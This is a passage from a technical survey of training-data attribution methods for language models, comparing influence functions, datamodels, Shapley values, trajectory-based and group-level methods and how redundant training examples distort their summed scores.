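This measure handles redundancy well. Suppose t has a variance of 1 before the model sees any data, and each copy has a noise variance of 1. The variance of t falls to 1/9 with eight copies and 1/10 with nine. Removing one of the nine copies loses 0.05 units of information, but removing all nine loses 1.15, more than twice the sum of the losses from removing each copy alone.

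Calculating information loss requires working with nearly the whole dataset for every group, and greedy selection isn't guaranteed to find a good group. The paper therefore uses information gain instead, which measures how much uncertainty would fall if the model learned only from the chosen group. A second copy of the same example adds less than the first (0.20 units compared with 0.35), so this method avoids picking many copies. Greedy selection is also guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest information gain possible for a group of the same size.

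Information gain favors variety among the chosen examples, so it can miss that a large group of near-copies is essential. The paper justifies the switch to information gain by proving that the two measures agree when the data is very noisy. In that limit, though, interactions between examples disappear, and both measures reduce to a sum of the members' separate scores.

The score also ignores whether an example pushed the model towards or away from its answer. In the version described, the variance doesn't depend on the labels. That may help to avoid mislabelled outliers, which often get large influence scores, but it makes the score less useful for explaining why a model gave one answer instead of another. The paper reports competitive results in three kinds of test: removing the selected examples, finding deliberately poisoned data, and choosing small training sets.

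### What an average hides

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) looks at a different weakness of sums. A total near zero could mean that no example in the group matters, or that some strongly help and others strongly hurt. Scores of 0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 add up to zero, and so do scores of 5, −5, 5 and −5.

The paper shows that the standard group estimate is equivalent to replacing all the group's members with one representative at their centre. It measures what this replacement leaves out with a quantity called Bregman information, which for a particular query is half the variance of the members' scores. In tests on three image classifiers, groups with more varied scores tended to have larger errors in their summed estimates.

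That is a useful warning sign, but it can't detect redundancy. The nine copies all have the same score, so the variance of the scores is zero even though their sum is wrong by a factor of ten. Choi and colleagues also point out that Bregman information doesn't set a limit on the error.

Their correction is more relevant to the nine copies. It splits the group into two clusters, calculates the parameter shift that each would cause, and reweights the two shifts. It chooses the weights by subtracting the group's own curvature from the total, as a Newton step does, but it only has to find two weights, so it doesn't need a new inverse of the full matrix. For identical copies, a single cluster is enough to give the exact answer.

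The table shows how well the estimates predicted the changes in loss. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions. Unlike rank correlation, R² falls if the predictions are the wrong size.

| Images and model | Share of data removed | R², one cluster | R², two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish, logistic regression | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Digits, multilayer perceptron | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-9 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

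Even the one-cluster version, which only rescales the original estimate, had a higher R² than the plain sum in all three cases. This supports the idea that much of the error is in the size of the estimate.

These tests were fairly easy, however, because Choi and colleagues removed random groups rather than whole groups of related examples, and compared their estimates with the PBRF rather than with retraining.

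### Language models and reasoning

Koh, Heo, Choi and their colleagues compared predicted and actual group effects using only classifiers or small regression models. None of them tested whether summed scores predict how removing a group of training examples changes a language model.

Heo and colleagues tested data selection on a language model, using seven tasks, two of them mathematical. GSM8K has word problems that need elementary arithmetic, and AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions. The other tasks covered common sense, science and reading comprehension. For each task, they chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on them.

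They built the selection greedily. At each step, the method added the example with the best combination of a high individual score and low overlap with the examples already chosen. These are the average results over five runs, in per cent:

| How the researchers chose the data | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Highest influence scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
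| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (similar text representations) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed (similar text representations) | 58.0 | 8.4 | 61.8 |
| Influence with pairwise terms | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

On GSM8K, a reasoning task, choosing the examples with the highest influence scores did far worse than choosing at random. Adding the pairwise terms and changing nothing else in the method raised accuracy from 19.4% to 52.7%. This is evidence that the examples with the highest individual scores can make a bad group.

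Overlap between examples may not explain the whole difference. The pairwise terms include each example paired with itself, which penalises any example that would move the parameters far in directions where the query's loss curves upwards. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding these outliers, which doesn't involve interactions between examples. Heo and colleagues did see direct signs of redundancy in experiments with small image classifiers, where the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes.

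Methods that simply looked for similar text did best on GSM8K, and Heo and colleagues suggest this is because its problems are so alike. The scores on AQuA are oddly low. Its questions have five options, so guessing would get about 20% right, and a result below 9% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. These tests therefore partly measure how well the selected data teaches the format.

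The experiment also can't show where Llama's existing mathematical ability came from, because the researchers selected data to fine-tune an already pretrained model instead of removing pretraining data.

### The cost of counting pairs

Once a group is chosen, its pairwise terms take little computation. A group of 10,000 pages has 100 million terms in the double sum, but adding up the 10,000 parameter shifts and then applying the query's Hessian once to the total gives the same answer. The work grows in proportion to the size of the group, and most of it is calculating gradients that the ordinary scores need anyway.

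Searching for a group is more demanding. Heo and colleagues' greedy method compares every remaining candidate with the current selection at each step, so its cost is proportional to

(number of examples to choose) × (number of candidates) × (length of each compressed gradient)

Choosing 13,534 examples from 270,000 takes about 3.7 billion dot products. If the selection is always 5% of the pool, doubling the pool quadruples the number of dot products. Selecting 5% of 3.1 billion pretraining documents would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁷, over 100 million times as many.

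An analyst who wanted to read only 500 documents would need about 1.6 trillion pairwise terms, which is much more manageable once the gradients are stored. But 500 varied documents would be only a sample of the data behind an ability, and the analyst would still have to find the rest of the group to estimate its total effect from the pairwise terms.

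## Other reasons why the scores may fail

Attribution could do badly on reasoning even if no two training examples taught the same thing. The scores may be inaccurate, or the effects they estimate may be too small to distinguish from the randomness of training. The scores may also measure influence on the probability of a text rather than on whether its answer is right.

In the toy model with nine copies, redundancy makes the sum of the scores badly wrong but leaves each copy's score nearly right. So if the scores of single examples disagree with the effects of removing them one at a time, redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

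### Errors in the calculation

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly on language models in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested DataInf and LiSSA, two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian, along with the plain dot product. They compared these methods with RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are and needs no gradients.

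In one task, the fine-tuning data contained 20 examples of harmful answers mixed with harmless ones. The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful example first when the fine-tuned Llama2 gave a harmful answer:

| Method | 20 harmless examples | 60 harmless examples | 230 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
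| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 8% |

When the model explained how to commit insider trading, the training example that DataInf ranked highest was about recycling paper, and the other two gradient-based methods ranked an explanation of linear regression highest.

Redundancy is a poor explanation for these results. The 20 harmful examples may have had small scores because they taught the model the same thing, but small scores alone wouldn't make the results much worse than guessing. The scores must have systematically favoured harmless examples. One possible reason is that these methods don't divide by the length of the gradient, so examples with long gradients can outrank the rest.

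The methods did much better on the task closest to reasoning. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ten types of simple arithmetic problem with worked steps, and the gradient-based methods ranked a problem of the right type first 94% to 99% of the time. The figures were 27% to 44% for matching sentences that express the same emotion and 14% to 54% for matching grammatical exercises. Recognising one of ten types of problem is far easier than finding the sources of arithmetic in pretraining data, but the results are not evidence that reasoning is especially hard for influence functions.

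They propose three causes for the poor results. The first is that damping outweighs the Hessian. A fine-tuned model's loss is flat in most directions, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the score is little more than a dot product. This would explain why the methods with a Hessian did about as well as the one without. But a matrix can be close to a multiple of the identity in nearly every direction and still affect the score a great deal through the few others. In the earlier example of damping, the multiplier for a flat direction was about a thousand times the one for the steepest direction. Training gradients tend to lie in the steep directions, because those are where the examples strongly affect the model's outputs.

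Another proposed cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods rose and fell during fine-tuning, while RepSim stayed accurate throughout.

Finally, Li and colleagues argue that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless data and by 91 points after the harmful data. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because they multiply the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores.

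Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, so better curvature estimates might have helped. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. They trained the networks on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits, then retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. More accurate curvature consistently gave scores that better predicted the results of retraining. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, or slightly better. Separate Gauss-Newton blocks for each layer did less well, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC.

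For a network with eight layers, they also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total loss of accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC:

| Simplification | After 10 passes over the data | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Using the Gauss-Newton Hessian | 72% | 5% |
| Treating layers as independent | 13% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC's approximation within each layer | −2% (a slight gain) | 9% |
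| Leaving out the eigenvalue correction | 18% | 39% |

The gaps between methods narrowed as the networks converged. Developers usually stop training language models before they converge, so the figures for early training may be a reason for caution about using the Gauss-Newton Hessian with these models. But the networks tested had no attention layers and learned only to classify digits, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

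Using curvature usually helps in language models. In the LoRIF experiments, EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining far better than the dot product did, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC was the best of the methods they tested on grammar. But they also cite fine-tuning experiments in which EK-FAC often did no better than leaving out the Hessian, and Li and colleagues found the same with DataInf and LiSSA. Accurate curvature may therefore matter more for tracing pretraining data than fine-tuning data.

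Researchers can separate estimation error from redundancy by recomputing the scores with a more accurate Hessian. If pages that teach algebra then rise in the ranking, their low ranks came at least partly from estimation error. If the single scores become accurate but their sum still falls far short of the group effect, redundancy is the better explanation. The calculation for the nine copies had this shortfall even with the exact second derivative, giving only a tenth of the group effect.

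### A target that moves with the random seed

An influence score can't predict the result of retraining if that result depends mostly on chance. Suppose the log-probability of an answer varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one document lowers it by 0.001 on average. To measure that effect with a standard error of half its size, researchers would need 80,000 independent runs with the document and 80,000 without it. If removing a group of documents lowered the log-probability by 0.5, one run with the group and one without it would probably be enough to notice the effect.

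Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how the whole distribution of a model's outputs over many training runs depends on the data. An example can change this distribution without changing its average. For instance, the log-probability of an answer might be −2 in every run without a certain document, but −1 in half of the runs and −3 in the other half with it. The document's average leave-one-out effect is then zero, even though it makes the log-probability vary between runs. The researchers look for examples of this kind as well as those that change the average.

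The same framework gives a new justification for influence functions. Unrolled differentiation calculates how extra weight on an example would change each training step and, in turn, the final parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions are a limit of this calculation, without assuming that the loss is convex. This is reassuring for large networks, where the original derivation doesn't hold.

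According to Hong and colleagues, the same research attributes much of the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining to random starting parameters and randomness in training. Some attribution scores may therefore look wrong only because the true effect was measured inaccurately. Averaging over enough seeds solves this problem but not redundancy, because removing any one of the nine copies changes little in any run.

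### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse Hessian. Its method samples many parameter settings near the finished model and checks whether the losses on the training example and the query tend to rise and fall together, rather than calculating how the best parameters would shift.

The samples come from a probability distribution that favours settings with low training loss close to the finished parameters θˢ:

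p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβJ(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θˢ‖²)

Here J is the average training loss and n is the number of training examples. A larger β favours low training loss more strongly, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to θˢ. With the sign convention that positive scores are helpful, the score is

score(z) = Cov(L(z, θ), L(query, θ))

Giving z more weight makes parameter settings with a low loss on z more likely. If those settings also tend to have a low loss on the query, the expected log-probability of the query rises, and the covariance between the two losses gives the rate. Researchers sample settings by taking training steps with random noise added, and record the losses along the way.

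The covariance exists even when the Hessian has no inverse. In a very small neighbourhood where the training loss is bowl-shaped, the covariance gives nearly the same ranking as a damped influence function, with the γ term as the damping. *Bayesian Influence Functions* reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions and scales better with model size. It is most useful for small, targeted searches, where fitting something like EK-FAC first would take most of the computation.

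The method isn't yet practical for a full pretraining corpus. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR, list its limits as about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues searched 50 times as many tokens for the sources of reasoning. It is also unclear how to choose settings such as β and γ, which determine how large a neighbourhood the method's samples cover.

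The covariance has the same problem with redundancy as the inverse Hessian. If the distribution for the nine copies is exp(−training loss), where the training loss is the whole expression that the toy model minimises, the parameter t has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1. Each copy's score for the behaviour t is still 0.01, so the scores again sum to a tenth of the group effect.

### Explaining the text instead of the answer

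Even a perfect influence score measures a page's effect only on the chosen quantity. For a reasoning question, this is usually the log-probability of a whole worked solution, most of which is wording and layout. Suppose a solution has 20 tokens, and only the last one is the answer. A page that raises the log-probability of each of the other 19 tokens by 0.01 adds 0.19 to the total, while a page that raises the answer's log-probability by 0.1 adds 0.1. The first page, which helps with layout, would rank higher even if it contained no arithmetic.

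Researchers can test whether the query measures the wrong thing by changing it and keeping the method the same. They could score only the answer, or the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for grammar. If pages that teach arithmetic then rise in the ranking, the original query was the problem. If redundancy were the cause instead, each page's score would stay low for either query.

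For broader traits, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the text's log-probability with a measurement inside the model. They start with a direction v in the model's internal representations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". One way to find such a direction is to train a simple classifier on the representations. If a(x) is the representation of the query x at a chosen layer, the strength of the concept is

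f(θ) = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The score estimates how extra weight on a training example would change the strength of the concept, instead of the probability of a particular sentence. This should make the method less likely to select examples that only share the query's wording.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of flawed data behaves badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and incorrect maths solutions, respectively. They then removed the most influential examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were.

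Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, although ordinary influence functions also substantially reduced the ratings. But the paper's overall conclusion is that the two are comparable. Both took just under 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example's representation points along v, took 57 seconds and was competitive in many settings.

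These results support the idea that the usual query can be wrong, but they don't show how to trace reasoning. In the experiment with flawed maths solutions, the ratings measured how evil the model's answers were, not how well it did maths. Applying the method to algebra would require a direction that represents solving equations correctly rather than writing in the style of a solution.

### Removing an example or rewriting it

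Attribution may also look useless because researchers test it with the wrong intervention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four open models by their influence on 300 abstentions, and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. The examples with the highest scores should encourage abstention, and those with the most negative should discourage it.

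Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. These changes didn't reliably work better than the same changes to random examples, and some moved the model in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. Other weights didn't help.

Luo and colleagues then kept the question in each selected example but replaced its answer with an abstention. The table shows how often the retrained models abstained on unanswerable questions:

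| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Most negative scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples always had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, but it also made the models abstain more often when they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, the share of justified abstentions fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on the group.

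The contrast was even clearer on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% with the original data and 82.5% after the researchers deleted the examples that should most encourage refusal. When they instead rewrote those examples so that the model complied, the score fell to 41.6%. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 63.1%.

We would expect much of this from redundancy. Deleting one of the nine copies lowers t from 0.9 to 0.889, and doubling the weight of one raises it only to 0.909. But changing one copy's value from 1 to 0 lowers t to 0.8, nine times the effect of deletion, because the changed copy now counts against the other eight. Rewriting an example can therefore have a large effect even when deleting it doesn't.

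Redundancy doesn't explain why some of the changes went the wrong way, though chance might if the true effects were small. Researchers could distinguish redundancy from a bad ranking by deleting more and more of the highest-scoring examples. If the examples are redundant, the effect should grow sharply once few alternatives remain. If the ranking is bad, deleting these examples should have little more effect than deleting random data.

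Rewriting is also a weaker test of where a behaviour came from. Many of the selected examples were questions that can't be answered, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Training a model to abstain on such questions could teach it to abstain even if the original examples had taught it nothing. The experiment shows that influence scores can find examples that are useful to rewrite when changing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that those examples caused the original behaviour.

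### How far the methods agree

If different methods gave similar rankings, poor results would be less likely to come from errors specific to one method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including maths and code, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

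When two methods used different kinds of information, one method's ranking of two documents was usually a poor guide to the other's. Only methods based on shared words and methods based on text embeddings predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise against using a quick text search to shortlist documents for a gradient-based method, although researchers often do this to save computation.

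Agreement among gradient-based methods was harder to interpret. Across whole rankings, scores computed with the Hessian had almost no correlation with scores computed without it, yet each was good at predicting which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings differ.

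Another explanation is that some of the rankings were reversed. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, which can be negative, so a method that exactly reverses another's ranking counts as predicting it perfectly. At 75% accuracy, Kendall's rank correlation would be about 0.5 or −0.5 for a single query. If the average over all queries is close to zero, the sign probably changes from one query to the next, which would mean the methods seriously disagree about which examples helped and which hurt.

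Schoenegger and Roth inspected 60 comparisons by hand, and the examples that the methods rated as similar are more encouraging for reasoning. In the maths and code data, different methods often picked out the same structurally similar examples, such as ones that broke a problem into steps in the same way. Methods based on gradients or embeddings found such examples even when they shared few keywords, whereas BM25 often matched stock phrases in the prompts.

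Redundancy may still be present when the methods disagree, because it lowers influence scores but not cosine similarities. The methods could also agree and still be inaccurate, since all the gradient-based ones in the comparison could miss the same group effect.

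## Methods that attribute behaviour to groups of data

Several methods try to capture effects that a small change in one example's weight misses. Some train models on many subsets of the data, and others divide credit among examples, follow the training run step by step, or score whole groups. Most still add up separate scores, so redundant examples cause errors, although these can be smaller than with influence functions.

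### Training on many subsets

Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. To build one, researchers train a model many times, each time on a different random subset of the data, and record the behaviour of interest after every run. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present:

predicted behaviour = constant + sum of w(z) over all examples z in the subset

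The weight w(z) is the example's score. It is roughly the average difference in behaviour between runs with z and runs without it.

This formula is additive, so it can't represent redundancy directly. But each weight comes from training runs that also leave out many other examples. Some of those runs contain few substitutes for z, so z makes more difference in them than in a model trained on everything. In the toy model with nine copies, if each run keeps a random half of the data, each copy gets a weight of 0.044, compared with an influence score of 0.01.

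The answer depends heavily on how much data each run keeps:

| Method | Sum for 9 copies (true effect 0.90) | Sum for 99 copies (true effect 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| Datamodel, runs keep 90% | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Datamodel, runs keep 50% | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Datamodel, runs keep 10% | 2.64 | 1.00 |

Keeping 10% of the data in each run gives almost the right answer for 99 copies but nearly three times the true effect for nine. For n copies, the sum is about right when each run keeps a share of roughly 1/√n, so no single share suits every group. For a group of 10,000 pages the share would be 1%, and a language model trained on 1% of its data might not be able to reason at all.

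Datamodels also require many training runs. At the earlier estimate of $2.75 million for one run of the largest Olmo 3 model, 1,000 runs, each on half the data, would cost about $1.4 billion.

### STRIDE

Dagli and colleagues avoid this cost by leaving the finished model unchanged and training a small correction for each subset, which they call a steering operator. The operator reads the model's internal representation of a text and shifts its predictions. Their method, STRIDE, has four steps:

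1. Assign every training example to several random subsets.
2. Train one operator per subset to make that subset's text more likely, while changing predictions on other text as little as possible.
3. Apply each operator to the query and record how much the query's loss falls.
4. Find individual scores, most of them zero, that add up to the recorded changes.

The last step minimises

½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

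where y lists the recorded changes, M shows which examples are in which subsets, and w contains the scores. The second term pushes small scores to zero, so it has the same drawback as TRAK's thresholding for an ability that depends slightly on many pages. The training objective also penalises operators whose effects don't add up, so it may suppress interactions before the researchers measure anything.

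STRIDE probably lacks the advantage datamodels have with redundant examples. Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the effects of retraining, but they don't retrain any models. Each operator starts from a model that has already learned from all the data. An operator for a subset with one of the nine copies therefore adds to what the model learned from the other eight, and doesn't show what would happen without them.

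The main test of STRIDE measured how well summed scores predicted the behaviour of language models after training on subsets of the data. The models had 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. For the largest, the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.167 for STRIDE and 0.114 for LoGra. A text-embedding method that doesn't use the language model scored 0.128. STRIDE's lead is small compared with what all the methods fail to predict. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one processor, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGra.

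### Sharing out the credit

An example's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it to the training set, averaged over every possible order of adding the examples. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its members. The values of all the examples add up to the total improvement, and interchangeable examples get equal values.

Suppose the toy model has two copies of its example. The fit t is 0 with no copies, 0.5 with one and 0.667 with both. Whichever copy comes first adds 0.5, and the other adds 0.167. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets

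(0.5 + 0.167) / 2 = 0.333

The two shares add up to 0.667, which is exactly the group effect. By comparison, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0.167 and an influence score of 0.111.

With nine copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. This corrects the ranking in the earlier case, where the behaviour was t + 0.1s and a single example taught s. That example had a higher influence score than any of the nine copies, but its Shapley value is 0.05. With 99 copies, though, each gets 0.01 and the single example ranks first again, so dividing credit fairly doesn't keep the members of a large group near the top of the ranking.

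Shapley values also do not predict the effect of removing part of a group. Four of the nine copies have shares that add up to 0.4, but removing them lowers t by only 0.067. For complementary groups, Shapley values underestimate the effect of removal. When groups A and B multiply to produce an output of 0.81, each gets a share of 0.405, but removing either one reduces the output to zero.

Calculating Shapley values normally requires training on a huge number of subsets of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that needs only the original run. For each training step, the method uses Shapley values to divide the fall in the query's loss among the examples in the batch, based on how much the loss would have fallen if the step had used only some of them. It then adds up each example's shares over the whole run.

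The simplest version assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, so examples don't interact and the result is the same as idealised TracIn. A second version allows for the curvature of the query's loss:

share(z) = η g_q · g_z − ½η² g_zᵀ H_q g_batch

Here η is the learning rate, g_q and g_z are the gradients of the query and the example z, H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss, and g_batch is the sum of the gradients in the batch. If other examples in the batch have gradients that point in a similar direction to g_z, the second term usually lowers z's share.

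For example, let t start at 0, let the training example and the query both have the loss ½(t − 1)², and let η be 0.5. The shares are then:

| Copies in the batch | Share of each, straight line | Share of each, with curvature | Actual fall in the query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With curvature included, the two shares add up to the actual fall. If the copies appear in consecutive steps instead of the same one, the first gets 0.375 and the second 0.094, because the model has less left to learn by then. Two identical pages can therefore receive very different credit just because they were used at different points in training.

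Wang and colleagues calculate the simple version during ordinary training, which adds almost no time but requires choosing the queries beforehand. When they applied the method to GPT-2's pretraining, about 16% of the training text had negative scores, and a model trained without that text learned faster. This is good evidence that the sign of the score is useful, but it doesn't test whether the method divides credit correctly within a redundant group.

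In one of their case studies, general text contributed a relatively large share at the beginning of training, whatever the task, while text closely related to the task dominated later. A method that uses only the finished model could miss the earlier contribution.

### Following the whole training run

Unrolled differentiation tracks how a small change in an example's weight affects the parameters over the course of training. The change shifts the parameters slightly when training uses the example. Each later step multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss, which shrinks the shift in directions of high curvature. The exact calculation requires storing the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024) that they knew of no exact calculation for a model with more than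 300,000 parameters.

Their own method, SOURCE, uses a few saved checkpoints instead. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Over K steps, an example's pull in a direction with curvature σ is multiplied by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the multipliers for curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 are about 0.01, 1 and 9.5. Damping of 0.1 gave similar multipliers in the earlier example (0.01, 0.91 and 9.1). Damping therefore has roughly the same effect as stopping training before the parameters have finished moving in flat directions.

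SOURCE can also separate stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, by giving each its own segment. It multiplies the computation of influence functions by the number of checkpoints, and Bae and colleagues used at most six. One variant reduces this multiplier to the number of segments, usually three.

The researchers tested SOURCE by retraining models on random halves of the data. When each method could use only one trained model, SOURCE predicted the results better than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn in every task. Its lead was especially large for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. The language tasks included fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The largest model in the experiments was GPT-2, with 120 million parameters.

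But good results on random halves are only weak evidence that SOURCE can predict the effect of removing a whole redundant group. Like influence functions, SOURCE estimates the effect of a tiny change in each example's weight and adds up these estimates for a group.

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, also differentiates through training. More precise derivatives remove some approximation errors, but the nine copies' scores still add up to far too little even when each score is exact.

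Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate such derivatives are in practice, though they did not include MAGIC. They removed an example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged and measured the change in loss. The biggest avoidable error came from using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes:

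| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the parameters' response as linear. In more detailed tests on image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. It may therefore be larger in pretraining, which takes a very large number of steps and usually has higher learning rates than fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues removed only one example at a time, so their correlations don't show how well the methods predict the effect of removing a group.

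### Scoring groups chosen in advance

If single examples hardly matter, it may make more sense to attribute behaviour directly to groups of examples. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that individual attribution may not be meaningful for a dataset with billions of examples, because removing one is unlikely to change the model by a statistically detectable amount.

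They divide the data into groups that don't overlap and calculate one gradient per group instead of one per example. This made attribution faster, with a maximum speedup of 10 to 50 times depending on the setting. But for influence functions, it doesn't correct the group effect, because the group's score is still the sum of its members' scores, so the nine copies get 0.09 again.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers formed the groups. On handwritten digits, the most important random groups of 64 examples were about half helpful and half harmful, so the examples' effects partly cancelled out. When the researchers clustered examples by their last-layer gradients, the most important group contained only helpful examples.

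The best result on language came from fine-tuning BERT on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Ley and colleagues removed the 75% of examples that TracIn ranked as least important and retrained the model. Accuracy was 46% when they ranked single examples and 83% when they ranked groups of 1,024. Guessing would give about 50%, so the single-example scores had probably left a badly unbalanced training set. Grouping helped, but it may have averaged out errors rather than captured interactions.

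Retraining without each group measures that group's actual effect. With 1,000 groups it takes 1,001 runs, however large the dataset. But the results depend on how the data is grouped. If someone splits the nine copies into three groups of three, removing any one group lowers t by 0.043. The three effects add up to 0.13, while removing all nine copies lowers t by 0.9, so retraining would also make each group look unimportant.

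To avoid this, an analyst must know which data can substitute for each other and put them all in one group. Ruis and colleagues found that JavaScript code and maths exercises both ranked highly for slope questions. Sorting the data by subject might put the code under programming and the exercises under maths. The model could then learn slopes from either group when the other was missing.

Larger groups reduce that risk, but Matlin and colleagues point out that broad categories can hide opposing effects, such as clear maths lessons that help and garbled formulas that hurt. Clustering by gradient avoids some arbitrary categories, but prose and code that teach the same procedure may have different gradients. Testing every combination of even 20 groups would take more than a million runs.

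### Measuring how much similar text there is

LMD3 avoids choosing fixed groups. Kirchenbauer and colleagues drop the usual assumption that only a small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour, and estimate how densely the training data covers the area around a query. They convert every text into a vector with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together. The density at query q is then

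density(q) = (1/n) × sum of K(x, q) over all n training texts x

where K is large when x is close to q and small when it is far away. The researchers then check whether the model does better on queries with a higher density.

Nine copies contribute nine times as much density as one, so redundancy doesn't hide them. But density doesn't estimate the group effect, because going from nine copies to 99 multiplies their contribution by 11 while t rises only from 0.9 to 0.99. The method also calculates density without the trained model, so it can't identify which nearby texts the model learned from.

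In a controlled test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data to which they had added exact copies or paraphrases of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This raised the density of the data around those questions, and that density reliably predicted the model's accuracy.

The results for pretraining were weaker. For Pythia 6.9B, the researchers divided the training data into about 3.5 billion short texts and estimated density from each query's 1,000 nearest neighbours and 10,000 random texts. Passages from the training data had lower perplexity where their nearest neighbours were denser, but density estimated from random texts showed a slight trend the other way. For MMLU, density didn't reliably predict a question's perplexity, although the correct answer had slightly lower perplexity where density was higher.

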